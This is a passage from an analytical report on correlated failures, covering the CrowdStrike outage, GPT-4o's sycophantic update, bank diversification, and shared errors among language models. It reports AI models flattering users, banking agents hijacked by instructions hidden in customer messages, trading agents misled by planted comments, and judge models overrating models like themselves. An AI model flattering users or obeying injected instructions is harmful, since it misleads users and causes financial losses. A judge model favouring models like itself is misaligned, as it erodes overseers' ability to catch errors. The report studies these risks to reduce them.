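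Changes that seem harmless can add up. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the honest reply scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w, so the honest reply wins as long as w is below 0.375. If three changes each add 0.15 to w, starting from w = 0, the honest reply stays ahead after any one or two of them, but the flattering reply wins after all three.

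Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, because OpenAI measured success partly by the same kind of ratings that had helped to cause it. Users can rate a sycophantic model higher than an honest one. The plant pathologists who tested T-cytoplasm in 1963 missed its weakness because they lacked the right strain of fungus. OpenAI did expose users to the sycophantic behaviour, but counted the result as an improvement on some of its measures.

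OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Not all of them would have used the faulty version in those few days, but those who did probably far outnumbered the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed.

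Users didn't have to repair anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. But restoring the old model could not undo any impulsive decisions they had already made on the faulty version's advice.

### The argument over software monoculture

Computer security experts had argued about shared designs long before either failure. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for an industry association, held that the dominance of Microsoft's products was itself a security risk. Daniel Geer restated the case in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). An attack can turn each computer it infects into a new attacker. It spreads most easily when all computers are alike, because the attacker only has to find the next one.

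In the same article, Dave Aucsmith replied that diversity has a cost. Companies standardise their computers because that makes them cheaper to buy and maintain, and a company with several systems would have to write its own applications for each. Airlines similarly limit the number of aircraft types they fly, although a design defect could then ground the whole fleet. RedMonk (2003) added that a company with two operating systems has to watch for flaws in both.

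Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the original report, reconsidered his position in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He argued that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. Two designs also provide little more diversity than one, whereas South American farmers traditionally grew hundreds of potato varieties. An attacker who needs only one way into a network can pick the weaker design.

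Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as harm. Adding a second design makes it more likely that at least one system fails but less likely that all of them fail, as in the example of the ten systems. Schneier's argument is stronger for a company whose secrets an intruder could steal through any one machine, while Geer's is stronger for a hospital that needs some of its computers to keep working.

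*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) describes a 2007 workshop held for the US Air Force, which planned to give all new desktop computers virtually the same software. The workshop supported the plan because experts could then secure one configuration carefully, and configuration mistakes were thought to be attackers' easiest targets. But it warned that attackers would next turn to flaws in the shared software. As a compromise, it proposed varying each copy automatically, for example by rearranging where a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attack written for one copy would usually crash another instead of taking it over.

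Rearranging each copy of a program takes much less work than writing several programs, but it does little for availability, since a crashed computer is still out of service. It also doesn't remove design errors, because every rearranged copy does the same thing. A CrowdStrike sensor with a different memory layout would still have tried to read a 21st value that did not exist.

In their replies to Geer, Aucsmith and Schneier observed that computers with the same operating system still differ in other ways, including their antivirus software. Schneier's example was the Storm worm, which infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. The 2024 outage supports their point in one respect, because over 99% of Windows machines were unaffected by CrowdStrike's update, mostly because they did not run Falcon. But the fault was in the security software, one of the layers that was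 supposed to provide the variety.

Having many customers on one design also has an advantage, and CrowdStrike's business depends on it. Adam Meyers, a senior executive, told Congress that when Falcon stops an attack on one customer, the company can use what it learns to protect all the others. This works only if new rules reach everyone quickly. Geer later accepted in ACM Queue that identical computers and varied ones each have advantages.

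### Several designs, staged rollout or fast reversal

In a staged rollout, the operator sends a change to a small share of users first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 10 million computers receive an update that makes them fail within an hour, and the operator withdraws it at the end of that hour. If withdrawing the update restores every machine, each loses one hour. If staff must instead repair each machine by hand, each is out of service for 72 hours.

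| | Machines affected | Hours lost if withdrawal restores them | Hours lost if staff repair them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One design, everyone at once | 10 million | 10 million | 720 million |
| Four equal designs, one of them faulty | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 180 million |
| One design, 1% of users first | 100,000 | 100,000 | 7.2 million |
| Four designs, 1% of users first | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.8 million |

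Staging cuts the loss to 1/100 and easy reversal cuts it to 1/72, so together they reduce it by a factor of 7,200. Using four designs cuts the loss from any one incident to a quarter, but updates then come from four sources. If each source is as likely to make a mistake as the single one was, incidents happen four times as often and the average loss is unchanged. Staged rollout is therefore cheaper and more effective than diversity against a fault that shows quickly.

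After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing rules in stages. It now tests them internally, sends them to customers who volunteer to receive them early, and then releases them to other customers. Customers can also wait longer or decline an update. Meyers warned that those who wait will lack the latest information about threats, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*.

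By a rough calculation, holding each CrowdStrike update back for an hour would have been worthwhile if the delay cost all customers together less than about $135,000. CrowdStrike said it had gone a decade without such an incident. At 11 updates a day, that would be about 40,000 updates, and dividing the $5.4 billion loss among them gives $135,000 each. Delaying a routine update could plausibly cost less than that, but delaying a rule that stops an attack already under way could cost much more.

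According to testimony at the House hearing, Symantec, another security firm, crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began to release updates in stages, added a way to return a computer automatically to a working state, and moved code out of the kernel. Seventeen years later, CrowdStrike was still not releasing updates to its rules in stages.

CrowdStrike did release new versions of the sensor itself in stages, but treated the rules as data that needed less caution than code. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, similarly released new software gradually, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes to its whole network at once. In November 2025 a faulty file for its bot-detection system caused an outage. Cloudflare has since changed its procedures so that a machine that cannot read a new file keeps using the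 old one. It expects that the same fault would now show up early in the rollout.

### Faults that a first stage would miss

Releasing an update to a small group first helps only if the fault appears before the operator extends the release. If the share of users grows from 1% to 10% to 100% on successive days, a fault that takes three days to show will already have reached everyone. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o, even with all of its users exposed.

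A first stage with 1% of ChatGPT's users would have been large enough to detect a small rise in thumbs-down ratings. Suppose users normally give 1% of conversations a thumbs-down, and a fault raises this to 1.1%. The standard error of the share in n conversations is √(0.01 × 0.99/n), so the increase equals three standard errors once n is about 90,000, and those users would generate that many conversations within a day. But if the fault makes people happier with their replies, a larger sample only makes the operator more confident that the change is good.

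Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) also suggests that faults in quality are slow to identify. The company spent about a month investigating complaints that its model Claude had become worse for some users, and traced them to three separate changes. One altered how much the model reasons by default, another accidentally discarded its earlier reasoning, and the third was an instruction to be less wordy. The changes affected the programming agent Claude Code and two other products, but not customers who reached the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface. Agents can therefore share a fault in the software around the base model rather than in the model itself.

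Some faults stay dormant through every stage of a rollout. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's sensor went through a staged rollout in February without causing a failure because no rule yet used the 21st value. If the trigger had been a particular date or a rare input rather than a later update, every machine could have failed at once despite the staging. Design diversity is more useful against such faults because it doesn't require anyone to notice them in advance.

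### One operator, or copies that nobody can recall

Central control made both failures large, but it also let the companies stop them quickly. OpenAI replaced the faulty model for everyone in about a day, whereas many npm projects depend on flawed packages long after a fix is available. CrowdStrike withdrew its file even faster, but it had less control over the result because the damage was on its customers' machines.

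Agents that depend on one operator share its other systems as well as its model. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 25 July 2026 an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that handles logins and other functions. Some users of ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex and the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models had errors during two periods, of 51 and 34 minutes. Companies that build separate agents on that interface, including financial firms, can all lose service for a reason unrelated to the model's design.

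But when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. If it has a flaw like GPT-4o's, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot remove the old copies. Each owner has to hear about the flaw, decide that it matters and replace their copy, and an owner who likes the faulty behaviour may refuse.

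A downloaded copy, however, is safe from the developer's later mistakes, like a project with a lock file. Separate copies are therefore safer than central control if the original model is sound and a later update is faulty. If the original model already contains the fault, central control is safer because the developer can still withdraw the model. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights could reduce the risk of spreading such a fault by first offering the model only on its own servers.

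## Banks and trading agents that make the same choices

CrowdStrike's customers failed together because one supplier sent them all the same file. Banks can become just as alike without a common supplier if each takes the same sensible precaution, usually diversification, which means spreading money over several assets so that a loss on one does not ruin the bank. If every bank diversifies in the same way, they all end up with the same mix of assets.

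### Two banks and two assets

The economist Wolf Wagner analysed this problem in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010). A simple example based on the same idea has two banks and two assets. Over a year, each asset loses a share of its value, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The two losses are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 0.8 of its money.

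If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, a given bank fails with a probability of 20%, and both fail with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both banks split their money equally between the assets, each fails when the two losses add up to more than 1.6. On a square whose sides represent the two losses, these outcomes form a triangle in one corner with two sides of length 0.4 and an area of 0.08, so each bank fails with a probability of 8%. Both banks hold the same portfolio, so they always fail together. Diversifying therefore lowers each bank's risk of failure from 20% to 8% but raises the risk that both fail from 4% to 8%.

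The additional joint failures occur when one asset has a very large loss and the other a fairly large one. If the losses are 0.95 and 0.7, only one specialised bank fails, but two diversified banks would each lose 0.825 and both fail.

| How the banks invest | A given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One asset each | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Each puts three-quarters in a different asset and a quarter in the other | 10.7% | 16% | 5.3% |
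| Both split equally between the same two assets | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Each splits equally between two assets that the other does not hold | 8% | 15.4% | 0.64% |

Banks would favour the equal split, as would a regulator who inspects them one at a time, but a regulator who mainly fears that both will fail would rather have them specialise. Beale, Rand and colleagues named this conflict in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (PNAS, 2011) and suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways. With four independent assets, as in the bottom row, each bank is as safe as with the equal split, and the two fail together much less often. With only two assets, uneven portfolios are a compromise between the equal split and specialising.

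In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (Nature, 2011), Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May compared banks with species in a food web. They warned that regulators who look only at the risk to each bank can miss the danger of all the banks doing the same thing.

Whether the equal split is worse overall depends on the cost of a joint failure. Suppose a single failure costs 1 and a joint failure costs C. Specialised banks have an expected cost of 0.32 + 0.04C, because exactly one fails 32% of the time and both fail 4% of the time. Identical banks fail only together, which happens 8% of the time, so their expected cost is 0.08C. They are therefore worse only if C exceeds 8. If each specialised bank failed only 1% of the time, C would have to exceed 198.

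These thresholds are high partly because the example rules out extreme losses, and uniform diversification is most dangerous when such losses can occur. Suppose instead that each asset's loss, in millions, exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1, and that a bank fails if it loses more than 10 million. A specialised bank then fails 1% of the time. Splitting the money lowers this only to 0.62%, because one enormous loss can ruin a mixed portfolio too, and it raises the chance of a joint failure from 0.01% to 0.62%. Identical banks are now worse if a joint failure costs more than about 3.2 times as much as a single one.

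### Loans that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Banks also lend to each other, so one bank's failure can cause losses at others. Suppose each of ten banks can absorb a loss of 10. If a bank loses more than that, it fails and passes the remaining loss to the banks that lent to it. The table shows how many banks fail in total when one bank suffers a small, medium or large loss.

| Who lends to whom | Loss of 45 | Loss of 90 | Loss of 145 |
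| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each bank borrows from one other, in a ring | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Every bank borrows equally from all the others | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal loans inside each | 1 | 5 | 5 |

When every bank borrows from all the others, the nine lenders share the first bank's excess loss, and each can absorb up to 10. Only the first bank fails after a loss of 100, but all ten fail after a loss of 101. Two separate groups do worse against the medium loss because fewer banks share it, but better against the large one because it cannot reach the second group.

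In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi found this kind of reversal in a model of unsecured loans between banks. More links make the system more stable as long as shocks stay below a threshold, according to the summary of their result in *Systemic risk in dynamical networks with stochastic failure criterion* (2014). Larger shocks spread through the same links. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) calls such networks "robust-yet-fragile", a phrase it credits to Haldane. A long record of easily absorbing small losses is therefore poor evidence that the system could absorb a large one.

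Banks and funds that never lend to each other can still harm each other if they own the same assets. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) models this effect among funds with overlapping portfolios. When one fund has to sell, the price falls, and every other fund that holds the asset loses money and may have to sell as well. Identical portfolios therefore expose banks to the same initial shock and also help distress spread between them.

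### Language models in a simulated market

Trading programs can cause the same problem if they react alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026) attributes the Flash Crash of 2010, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, to algorithms with similar rules. The study tested whether language models also trade alike by giving seven of them the same 64 trading situations. These varied in how far the asset's price was from its true value, how the price had moved, how volatile it was and what analysts thought.

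The researchers averaged five answers from each model in each situation. They then removed the part of its trading that the gap between price and value could explain, since that part pushes the price towards the true value. Across all 21 pairs of models, the remaining behaviour was more similar in pairs with higher average scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Averaging over ever more models could not reduce the variance of this behaviour below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. By the effective-number formula, any number of such models is equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

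Models from the same developer were not significantly more alike than models from different developers. The researchers conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of the similarity. This evidence is weak because the study lists two models from each of four developers, so only about three of the 21 pairs could have shared a developer. The result for capability also rests on only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. Some of the similarity may be harmless, because capable models could agree on a sensible response to volatility or analysts' opinions.

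The researchers then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value rose from $100 to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest traded at random. The price rose when the traders together bought more than they sold, and fell when they sold more. The researchers measured instability by the average distance between the price and the true value, and by how much the price fluctuated.

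When the language models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they replaced more of the random traders. In markets without random traders, the average error was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These differences matched how aggressively each model traded when it detected a gap between price and value. Agreement among traders is useful when they are right, because they all push the price toward the true value.

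In another version, all the agents received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. Suppose the price is $100 and the true value has just risen to $120. An agent that marks the value down by a quarter arrives at $90, so it sells when it should buy. In markets where language models did all the trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The misled agents all made the same mistake, so their errors didn't cancel out the way random traders' errors partly do.

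When the comments were neutral, every order moved the price towards the true value. When they were misleading, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, which fits the study's title, but three models are too few to establish that capability was the reason. Misleading comments also raised volatility less in Sonnet's market than in the other two. The finding that more capable models behave more alike therefore comes from the 64 trading situations, and the market simulations only show the effects that similar behaviour can have.

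### Would a mixture of models help?

Each simulated market contained only one family of language models, so the experiment did not test a mixture directly. The researchers addressed the question with algebra instead. They divided the remaining behaviour into a part that all agents share, a part that only agents of the same family share, and a part unique to each agent. If the first two account for shares s and f of the variance, and a large population consists of K equally common, independent families, the average correlation between two agents is about

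s + f/K

Suppose s is 0.2 and f is 0.4. With one family, the correlation is 0.6, so even a huge population is equivalent to only 1.7 independent traders. With four families, the correlation falls to 0.3 and the equivalent number rises to 3.3. Adding more families can't raise that number above 5, because s, the part that all agents share, remains. Mixing families therefore helps in proportion to f, but the comparison between developers was too small to measure f well.

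Misleading comments that every agent reads increase s, and using different models does little to prevent this if the comments mislead all of them. Firms would also have to give their agents different sources of information. In the simulations, s was also large partly because all the agents started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or stock at about the same time. Real traders start with different holdings, which should make them less alike than the simulated agents.

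Different kinds of AI may also behave differently. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments for the European Central Bank that compared language models with Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. The Q-learning agents coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run, in which investors withdraw because they expect others to. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

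This result means we can't assume that language models always behave alike. It doesn't contradict the finding that capable models resemble each other, because the two studies used different tasks and comparisons. The result also shows a drawback of variety, since a supervisor may find a market of unpredictable agents harder to anticipate than one of uniform agents.

### The capital that a fleet of agents needs

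A bank that uses AI agents can hold capital to cover the losses they cause, and it needs more if the agents often fail together. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculated that a bank with 256 agents needs $153 of capital per agent if the agents are independent and $782 if they share a base model, the figures given near the beginning of this report. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They got the figures from a simulation rather than from losses at real banks, and they describe all the parameters as illustrative.

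In the simulation, an agent serves customers and takes 12 consequential steps in each session. An attacker, for example someone who hides malicious instructions in a customer's message, strikes in 3% of sessions. An attack raises the chance of a financially harmful action at each step from 0.4% to 18%. Over 12 steps, the chance of at least one such action rises from

1 − 0.996¹² ≈ 5%

to

1 − 0.82¹² ≈ 91%

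The bank's chance of catching the damage in time and repairing it falls from 85% to 25%, and each harmful action reaches two and a half times as far.

The difference between $153 and $782 arises because agents on the same base model tend to come under attack together. Each agent has a hidden score, partly its own and partly shared across the fleet, and an attack succeeds when the score falls below a certain level. Nagaraj and Lee assume a correlation of 0.55 between the scores. When one agent is under attack, the probability that another given agent is too is therefore about 23%, compared with 3% if attacks were independent.

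The 0.55 is not based on data, so the fivefold gap between the two fleets is not an estimate of what banks would save by using several base models. Models from different developers can share weaknesses, so a mixed fleet would probably need more than $153 per agent. The finding that adding agents cannot remove the risk they share is more robust.

The dollar figures also exclude the worst outcomes, because they cover only losses that money can make good, and capital cannot recall leaked data or reverse an irrevocable payment. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a bank has to prevent such harm by making the dangerous action impossible in advance, for example by not letting agents make irrevocable transfers. Such a limit would protect the bank even if every agent had the same flaw.

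### Shared suppliers of AI in finance

Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) reports that the three largest suppliers provided 44% of the third-party AI models that UK financial firms used in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. But only about a third of AI uses in British finance rely on third parties, according to an official quoted in Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services* (2025). If the two figures are comparable, the three largest suppliers account for roughly 15% of all uses. That is far from a monoculture, although a count of uses gives a minor office tool the same weight as a system that approves loans.

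In November 2026 the European Central Bank published Weistroffer (2026), *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. The measurements reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) mostly concern the spread of AI. About 20% of EU businesses used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024. Between January and August 2025, the share of task-related conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai in which users handed the task to the AI rose from 27% to 39%. According to an indicator developed for the paper, a sizeable share of companies, mainly in information technology and finance, were exposed to opportunities and risks from AI.

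Weistroffer's paper warns, without giving a measurement, that financial institutions with shared suppliers could face common risks even if they use AI for different tasks. For example, if one bank scores loans and another detects fraud with the same supplier's model, a single outage could stop both. The two banks would not necessarily make the same wrong decisions, since a flaw that distorts loan scores may have no effect on fraud detection. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) similarly warns that heavy reliance on a few providers increases operational risk. Weistroffer's paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

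The situation modelled in the simulations of trading agents is only beginning to develop. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. But Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said most uses still involve limited autonomy, and agents are only starting to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategy. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June 2026, Breeden says the financial system will probably evolve quickly into one where AI agents devise and carry out such strategies themselves.

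Insurers worry about shared suppliers because one fault could lead many customers to claim at once. *AI Resilience* (University of St.Gallen, 2026) presents a report by the university and Zurich Insurance Group, which warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses, so one failure could affect many businesses and even whole industries. The CrowdStrike outage shows that this can happen with ordinary software, but the report's warning does not establish how likely it is with AI. Market shares can indicate how many firms would lose service if one supplier failed, but they are a much weaker guide to the risk that models from different suppliers make the same mistakes.

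## How often different language models make the same mistake

A bank that buys models from three developers has three different designs only if a question that misleads one model doesn't usually mislead the others. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Correct answers are less informative, because any two good models agree on most of them.

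### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of language models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answered incorrectly. The data come from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

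When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

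On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures agreed about 40% of the time. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. Choosing models that differ in both therefore removes only about a third of the agreement above chance.

On HELM, having the same developer added 2.2 points to the agreement between two models, and accuracy mattered much more. The expected agreement between two models from different developers rises from 60% to 74% when each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. A company that buys the best model from each of several developers therefore gets models that are especially likely to share their remaining errors.

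Some of this agreement comes from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a test used on the Hugging Face leaderboard. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and it was marked wrong, but six of those questions had an incorrect answer key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, but they produce what looks like the strongest evidence of a shared flaw.

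### Models that grade and train other models

Shared mistakes matter most when one model has to catch another's errors. Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers or to write training data for them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call both uses AI oversight, and developed a measure of similarity called CAPA to study them. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent:

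(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they instead agree on 83%, their score is (0.83 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.51. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

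Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether other models' written answers were correct, without showing them the right answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

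Kim and colleagues found the same problem on the leaderboards. When a model used as a judge shares another model's mistake, it marks the wrong answer as correct. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

Similarity also reduces what one model can learn from another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, and the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially differed more. They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so checks by other models may become less useful as models improve.

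### Allowing for difficult questions

These comparisons with chance treat all questions as equally difficult. Suppose instead that 20% of questions are hard and the rest are easy. Each model has an 80% chance of getting a hard question wrong and a 5% chance for an easy one, so its overall error rate is 20%. On any particular question, the models fail independently.

| | All questions equally hard | One-fifth of questions hard |
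| --- | --- | --- |
| One model is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Two given models are both wrong | 4% | 13% |
| Five given models are all wrong | 0.03% | 6.6% |

As in Eckhardt and Lee's model of independently written programs, the hard questions alone make the models fail together far more often.

A method from educational testing, item response theory, separates this effect from other kinds of similarity. It estimates each model's chance of answering a question correctly from

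aθ + d

where θ is the model's ability, d is higher for easier questions, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A researcher subtracts this estimated chance from the actual result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The adjusted correlation between two models is the correlation between what remains for each. In the example above it would be zero.

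In the August 2026 working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner applied this adjustment to records of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA score was 0.498, but the median adjusted correlation was −0.018. The two figures are on different scales, so their difference has no exact meaning, but the second suggests that a typical pair of models failed together about as often as the difficulty of the questions would predict. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. When Zinner gave 1,500 new questions to ten models, a small positive dependence of 0.068 remained.

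The data published with the working paper are not enough to repeat every analysis from the models' answers, but academic research supports its main result. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues and added question difficulty to the analysis. The correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

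### When a shared flaw looks like a hard question

Jo and colleagues also explain why this result doesn't rule out shared flaws in the models. The method has no outside information about which questions are hard, so it infers difficulty from how many models fail. If all the models had learned the same false claim from the same web pages, nearly all of them would get a question about it wrong, and the method would classify the question as hard even if most people could answer it easily. Similarly, a plant pathologist who examined only corn with T-cytoplasm in 1970 would have concluded that race T was a severe disease of corn, and would have had no reason to suspect that the cytoplasm made the plants susceptible.

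Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with the HELM data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training and architecture, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added other developers' models, a correlation among the OpenAI models appeared, because some questions that had seemed hard turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. They also proved that an analysis with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement.

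They could not determine whether the models on HELM share flaws beyond what the difficulty of the questions would explain. They concluded that some models on Hugging Face do, because the models formed two clusters that seemed to match their developer and model family rather than the subjects they were good at.

Zinner's −0.018 is therefore good evidence that a typical pair of models shares few mistakes beyond those common to language models in general. But it gives no reason to rule out a flaw that language models have in common, which would be the kind most likely to cause a systemic failure.

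The adjustment is most useful for choosing a remedy. If models fail together because a task is hard for all of them, adding another developer's model will not help much. The operator would do better to identify the hard cases and pass them to a person or a specialised program. If a flaw is confined to one group of models, replacing one of them with a model from outside the group should help.

Models can also fail together because they receive the same bad information. In a second working paper, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake*, Zinner (2026) gave eight model services tasks that contained planted errors. In one condition all eight received the same error, and in the other each received an error drawn at random from the same pool. All eight failed to repair the error on 7.0% of tasks when it was shared, compared with 4.6% when the errors were separate. The average failure rate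 would not have revealed this difference, because it was nearly the same in both conditions (59.9% with a shared error and 59.2% with separate ones). The result is only suggestive, because the experiment did not meet all the criteria Zinner had set in advance for confirming the effect.

In Zinner's August tests, switching to a different model service did more to keep the models from failing together than changing the source of the evidence did. The tests therefore do not support relying on separate sources of information alone.

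### Choosing models by how well their answers compress together

An operator who wants models that fail independently usually can't test every combination on the task in question. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a measure that needs only samples of the models' ordinary writing. It relies on data compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its patterns. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves space compared with compressing each separately. The distance between texts x and y is

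(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is one text followed by the other. If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the two together to 700, the distance is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. If they had less in common and compressed to 850 together, it would be 0.9.

Two texts can also appear similar just because they have similar lengths or use the same characters equally often. To correct for this, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes in each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances could predict. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their responses.

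They calculated this measure for 38 models from 20 providers, using responses to 100 open-ended requests. They then examined how often each of 703 pairs gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science. Pairs further apart on the measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122.

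This relationship is weak. Squaring the correlation suggests that the measure accounts for only about 5% of the remaining differences in how pairs rank for shared errors. The correlation also depends on the method for measuring similarity of meaning, and weakened to −0.128 and −0.106 with two stronger methods.

Even so, the measure helped when Tieman and Markou used it to choose groups of five models that vote on each answer. They compared the 200 most diverse of about 500,000 possible groups with equally capable groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer.

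Tieman and Markou attribute the modest effect partly to the models, which came from 20 providers but offered "little diversity to exploit". All these results concern questions with fixed answers, and nobody has yet shown that the measure predicts joint failures among agents that use tools.

### How far a count of providers overstates diversity

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven developers were worth about two independent judges, so counting developers overstated the number of independent judges more than threefold. Kim and colleagues' third dataset gives an even lower number. They had 20 models from five developers rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared these ratings with their own ratings of a quarter of the combinations. For models of average accuracy from different developers, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. Sharing a developer raised it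 by only 0.02, too little to distinguish from no effect.

The effective-number formula implies that any number of models whose errors have a correlation of 0.65 are equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent raters. Choosing models from several developers instead of one hardly raises this limit. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because an odd rating by the researchers would make all the models appear wrong in the same direction and so inflate the correlation.

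Zinner likewise grouped models by which questions they failed and compared the groups with the models' developers. The agreement was 0.012, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce. The other studies find that a shared developer makes some difference, but knowing the developer is a poor guide to which models will fail together.

The low effective numbers include the effect of difficult questions, which the adjusted correlations remove. The unadjusted figures are the right ones for estimating how often a panel of models will fail together, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether it comes from a hard question or a shared flaw. On the tasks studied so far, models from five to seven developers provided roughly two independent opinions. That ratio could be better or worse for other tasks.

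### Two employers and one hiring algorithm

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same or similar models. Hiring is the best-studied setting where this might happen. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a more accurate algorithm can make the average hire worse when employers share it, even if nothing unusual happens.

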